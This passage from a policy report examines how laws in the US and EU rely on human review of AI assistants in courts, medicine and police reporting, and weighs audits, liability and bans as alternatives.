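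Judges who are willing to reject risk scores may be less willing to reject advice from an AI assistant. Warren and colleagues find that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice rather than as binding, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed. But a risk score comes without an argument, whereas an assistant can argue that a defendant is dangerous and cite the case file. In Chanda's study, physicians were far more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Judges have more practice than doctors at testing arguments, though they usually have a lawyer on each side to point out the weaknesses.

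Commissioners in Dane County could also judge the PSA against information it did not use. If an assistant summarises the officer's account and the criminal record before recommending bail, the judge may check the recommendation against a summary with the same mistake. The risk would be greatest in a system like Utah's, where the judge hears from nobody. If an assistant such as Draft One also helped write the officer's account, the judge might have no independent description of the arrest.

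An assistant could also do better than a score for the same reason. It can read that a defendant missed court because of a stay in hospital, whereas the PSA adds two points whatever the reason. Whether that helps depends on how well the assistant separates useful details from irrelevant ones, which judges themselves find hard.

Assistants are also harder to evaluate than a fixed formula, because their advice can change with the wording of the request or an update to the model.

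A court could still use Dane County's design to test an assistant for bail decisions. The court would have the assistant generate advice for every case, show that advice to the judge in a random half, and keep the same version of the model throughout. The unknown *T* would again cancel out. But in Dane County, two groups of about 950 cases gave a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many cases, and the supplier might replace the model before the court had collected them.

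## Laws that rely on human review

A judge who sees a risk score still makes the decision, and lawmakers have relied on the same arrangement for AI in medicine and policing. US law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its advice. The European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems. California and Utah make police officers vouch for reports that AI helped to write. All these laws rest on the premise that a named person who can check an assistant's output will catch its errors, but none of them expressly requires anyone to measure how often that happens.

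### The US exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet.

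1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

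Software that meets all four criteria does not need FDA clearance, and its maker is free of a device maker's other duties, such as reporting injuries. An assistant that answers doctors' questions from journals and guidelines could qualify, but software that makes recommendations to patients could not. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. Whether software counts as a device depends on its intended use, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment matters legally.

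To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software uses and how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using published studies remains a device because the doctor cannot open the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure demands in the previous (2022) guidance as almost impossible to meet.

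A language model can cite a guideline without showing how it got from the guideline to its advice. The doctor can still read the guideline and judge whether it supports the advice, which is probably more useful than seeing how the model reached it. But citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as they seem to have done for the physicians in Chanda's study. The legal condition concerns what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

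The FDA does take automation bias into account in its guidance. It reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore avoid regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports this distinction, since time pressure made experts' AI-induced errors larger but not more frequent.

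The 2026 guidance relaxes one requirement for software makers. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when the alternatives would be padding. But if the software wrongly presents one antibiotic as the only suitable choice, the doctor sees no second option that might raise a doubt.

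The guidance is final but not binding. The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA cannot drop them, but it can change how it interprets and enforces them.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that simple devices certified by their own makers do not. The Act also lists high-risk uses in policing, justice and emergency care. These include AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law. *Recital 61*, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, cites the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reason for including it.

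The European Commission has published examples for each area, including the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Deciding which emergency patients to see first; sorting mental-health crisis messages by urgency | Transcribing emergency calls |
| Police and probation | Estimating whether a detained person will reoffend; assessing the reliability of evidence | Predicting where burglaries will happen; sorting records into a case file |
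| Courts | Drafting judgments; researching the law for a judge | Administrative work, such as removing names from rulings |

These classifications are not settled law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some of the exemptions depend on human review. Software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. A tool that summarises an interview with an applicant is exempt if the official was present and can check the summary. None of the Commission's law-enforcement examples is a product like Draft One, but Draft One's maker could argue that it is exempt too, because an officer who was at the scene can check the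 draft. A supplier can therefore be released from the duty to make human review effective because somebody is expected to review the output.

General assistants are also hard to classify because classification depends on both a system's intended purpose and how an organisation uses it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. A court clerk who asks a general assistant to draft an order is using it for work that the Act treats as high-risk, even if the supplier never intended the assistant for courts.

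### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

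Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since teaching students about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiments. An interface could satisfy the law's wording with a warning that users soon stop reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might instead test whether oversight works, including through experiments with the people who do it.

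The organisation using the system also has a duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that organisations often offer an organisational chart as proof. A chart does not show whether the reviewer it names has ever corrected the system.

The EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing or border control where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

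None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for medical devices and other regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

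Systems on the market before those dates will need to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged device indefinitely without the oversight measures. The Commission can also waive some of the Act's requirements for devices where existing device law gives equal protection.

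The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to employers. They must now help their staff develop "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Users of high-risk systems will still have to appoint competent overseers once the rules for those systems take effect.

### Police reports in California and Utah

Both state laws are already in force. California's SB 524 is now *Penal Code section 13663*, and Utah's SB 180 is titled *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

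| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Covers | Reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any police record that generative AI helped to create |
| Disclosure | A set statement and the name of each AI program | A statement that the record contains AI-generated content |
| Officer confirms | Having reviewed the report, and that its facts are true and correct | Having read and reviewed it for accuracy |
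| First AI draft | Police keep it as long as the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI and which footage it used | No requirement |

Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote California's law, pointed to hallucinations and to the influence of police reports on whether the state takes away someone's freedom (Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*). Utah's legislature passed its law unanimously, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*.

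California's law is much more useful than Utah's once a dispute has begun, because the court can use the first draft to see whether a false line came from the software or the officer. With Utah's disclaimer, the court would know only that AI was involved. Commissioner Fenzel faced this problem in Arizona, where the officer's account could not be separated from the software's.

Even California's law might not have helped Fenzel, who wanted to see what the officer had originally told Truleo. The law requires police to keep the AI's first draft and to identify any "video and audio footage" used to create it, but it is unclear whether a dictated account counts as footage. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which protects officers from having the software's words treated as their own but may make the draft harder to use against them in court.

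California's definition leaves out some riskier uses. An officer who types a few facts into ChatGPT and asks for a report isn't using a camera recording or dictation, so the law may not apply. The law also covers only state and local agencies. The immigration agent whom Judge Ellis criticised would have fallen outside it on both grounds. Utah's broader definition would cover a local officer who did the same.

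Neither statute requires the officer to watch the footage before signing, or anyone else to check a sample of reports against it. California's statute preserves the evidence needed for such a check but leaves the checking to police managers, defence lawyers and courts.

### What review needs in order to work

A reviewer can correct an error only if they have time to look for it, information that would expose it, the skill to recognise it and the authority to act on it. A weakness in any one of these limits the value of the rest. Suppose a reviewer has enough time in 80% of cases and revealing information in 70%, recognises the error in 80% of the cases where both are present, and acts on it 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the reviewer will correct:

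0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 40% of errors

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why adding reviewers has limited value. A second reviewer who has the same information but judges it independently would raise the share to about 57%. No number of reviewers could raise it above 70%, because in the other cases nobody has the information that would reveal the error.

Buyers have more reason to cut the time for review than any other condition it depends on, because they often adopt an assistant to save time. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from its exemption, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not have time to review ordinary ones either. None of the laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

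Lawmakers most often neglect the condition that reviewers have information independent of the system. A clinical officer at Penda could examine the patient, and a police officer remembers the arrest, but the doctors reviewing Doctronic's renewals saw only what the system had collected. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers interpret a system's output, but this does not give overseers another source to compare it with.

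A reviewer's skill depends on the task as well as the person. Surgeons mostly ask OpenEvidence about non-surgical topics, yet the FDA's exemption requires only that the user be a health professional, not a specialist in the topic. Reviewers may also lose skill or attention after using AI for a long time, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests, so those who were competent when a hospital appointed them may need retesting.

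Reviewers' authority depends on whether they feel free to overrule the AI, as well as on whether they are permitted to. Dane County's commissioners felt free to ignore the risk score, while Penda's officers knew that managers were comparing their rates of unresolved alerts. Reviewers may also not use the authority they have. In Adams's experiment, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports lower but did not reject them more often.

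### Responsibility without control

The best-known case against these rules is policy scholar Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies require, but that the promise of oversight still makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, he argues, blame falls on the human reviewer instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

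The FDA's exemption fits this argument well. The supplier avoids device regulation because the doctor is supposed to review the recommendation. The doctor takes on more responsibility but may have no way to test the software and no say in whether the hospital buys it. Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, by contrast, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible.

But a reviewer who misses many errors can still prevent harm by catching others, as the physicians in Chanda's study did when they kept correct answers that the assistant contradicted. Review rules can also create a record, such as the first draft and signed report that California police must keep. And some reviewers should be more careful if they know they will have to answer for a mistake and think somebody might discover it.

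Whether it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible depends on what the reviewer could have known. An officer who signs an account of an arrest was there and can usually watch the recording, so the officer should catch a false statement about who held the knife. A general practitioner who accepts a plausible but incomplete cancer plan may have had no realistic chance of noticing the omission. The case for California's signature requirement is therefore stronger than the case for treating any clinician's review as a substitute for regulating the software.

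Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny before adoption; he does not propose simply removing the human. A hospital could produce such evidence by planting realistic errors in test cases and counting how many its doctors caught. The test would also show whether the doctors had started rejecting good advice.

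### Alternatives to relying on a reviewer

Requiring approval before use puts the burden of proof on the supplier. Regulators already require it for many medical devices, and it can keep a dangerous product from reaching patients. But in Europe, suppliers of listed high-risk systems for police and courts will mostly assess their own systems, because the Act currently provides outside assessors only for biometric systems. Approval also becomes outdated when the supplier changes the model, and the tests could miss a backdoor. The tests should include the people who will use the product, since the chatbots in Bean's study performed much better alone than when members of the public used them.

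Incident reporting can reveal faults that testing missed, and one hospital's report could protect patients at hundreds of others that use the same assistant. Article 73 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes draft EU guidance on how to judge whether the AI caused an incident and when a supplier counts as aware of it. Both questions are hard to answer when the system is an assistant, because suppliers seldom learn what happened to patients and a doctor who accepted wrong advice may record the result as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

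Outside auditors can find errors that nobody reported and measure what share of errors reviewers catch. An auditor in California could take a random sample of police reports and check the first draft and signed version of each against the footage. If the drafts contained 50 errors and 20 remained in the signed reports, the officers caught 60%. A fairly small sample can reveal a common problem. If 2% of reports contain a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in 150 reports is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, assuming the auditor recognises it. Watching the footage would be expensive, though, and an audit may come too late for a defendant who has already pleaded guilty.

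The AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, can appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. It mainly supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model. Many hospital and police products run on another company's model, so national authorities will often be responsible for checking them.

Making suppliers liable gives the company best able to fix a fault for every customer at once a reason to be careful. Laws that require human review may weaken this incentive, because a supplier can argue that the doctor or officer should have caught the mistake. Courts could divide the damages according to what each party could have prevented, but they would need logs of the assistant's advice and the reviewer's response. Liability also does little for people who cannot afford to sue or never learn that an assistant was involved.

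Bans do not depend on anyone's vigilance. The AI Act bans police from predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. This ban is narrow, and the Commission treats a tool that estimates a detained suspect's risk of reoffending as high-risk but lawful, because verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. The CCBE, which represents European bars and law societies, joined civil society groups in 2022 in calling for bans on some uses that the Act only regulates (CCBE, 2025).

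A ban also gives up any benefit the tool might bring, and people can break it secretly, as the intern in Judge Neals's office did. A ban is easiest to justify where no reviewer could check the output properly, as when ChatGPT writes an account of why an officer used force. Only the officer could correct that account, and the officer has an interest in accepting it.
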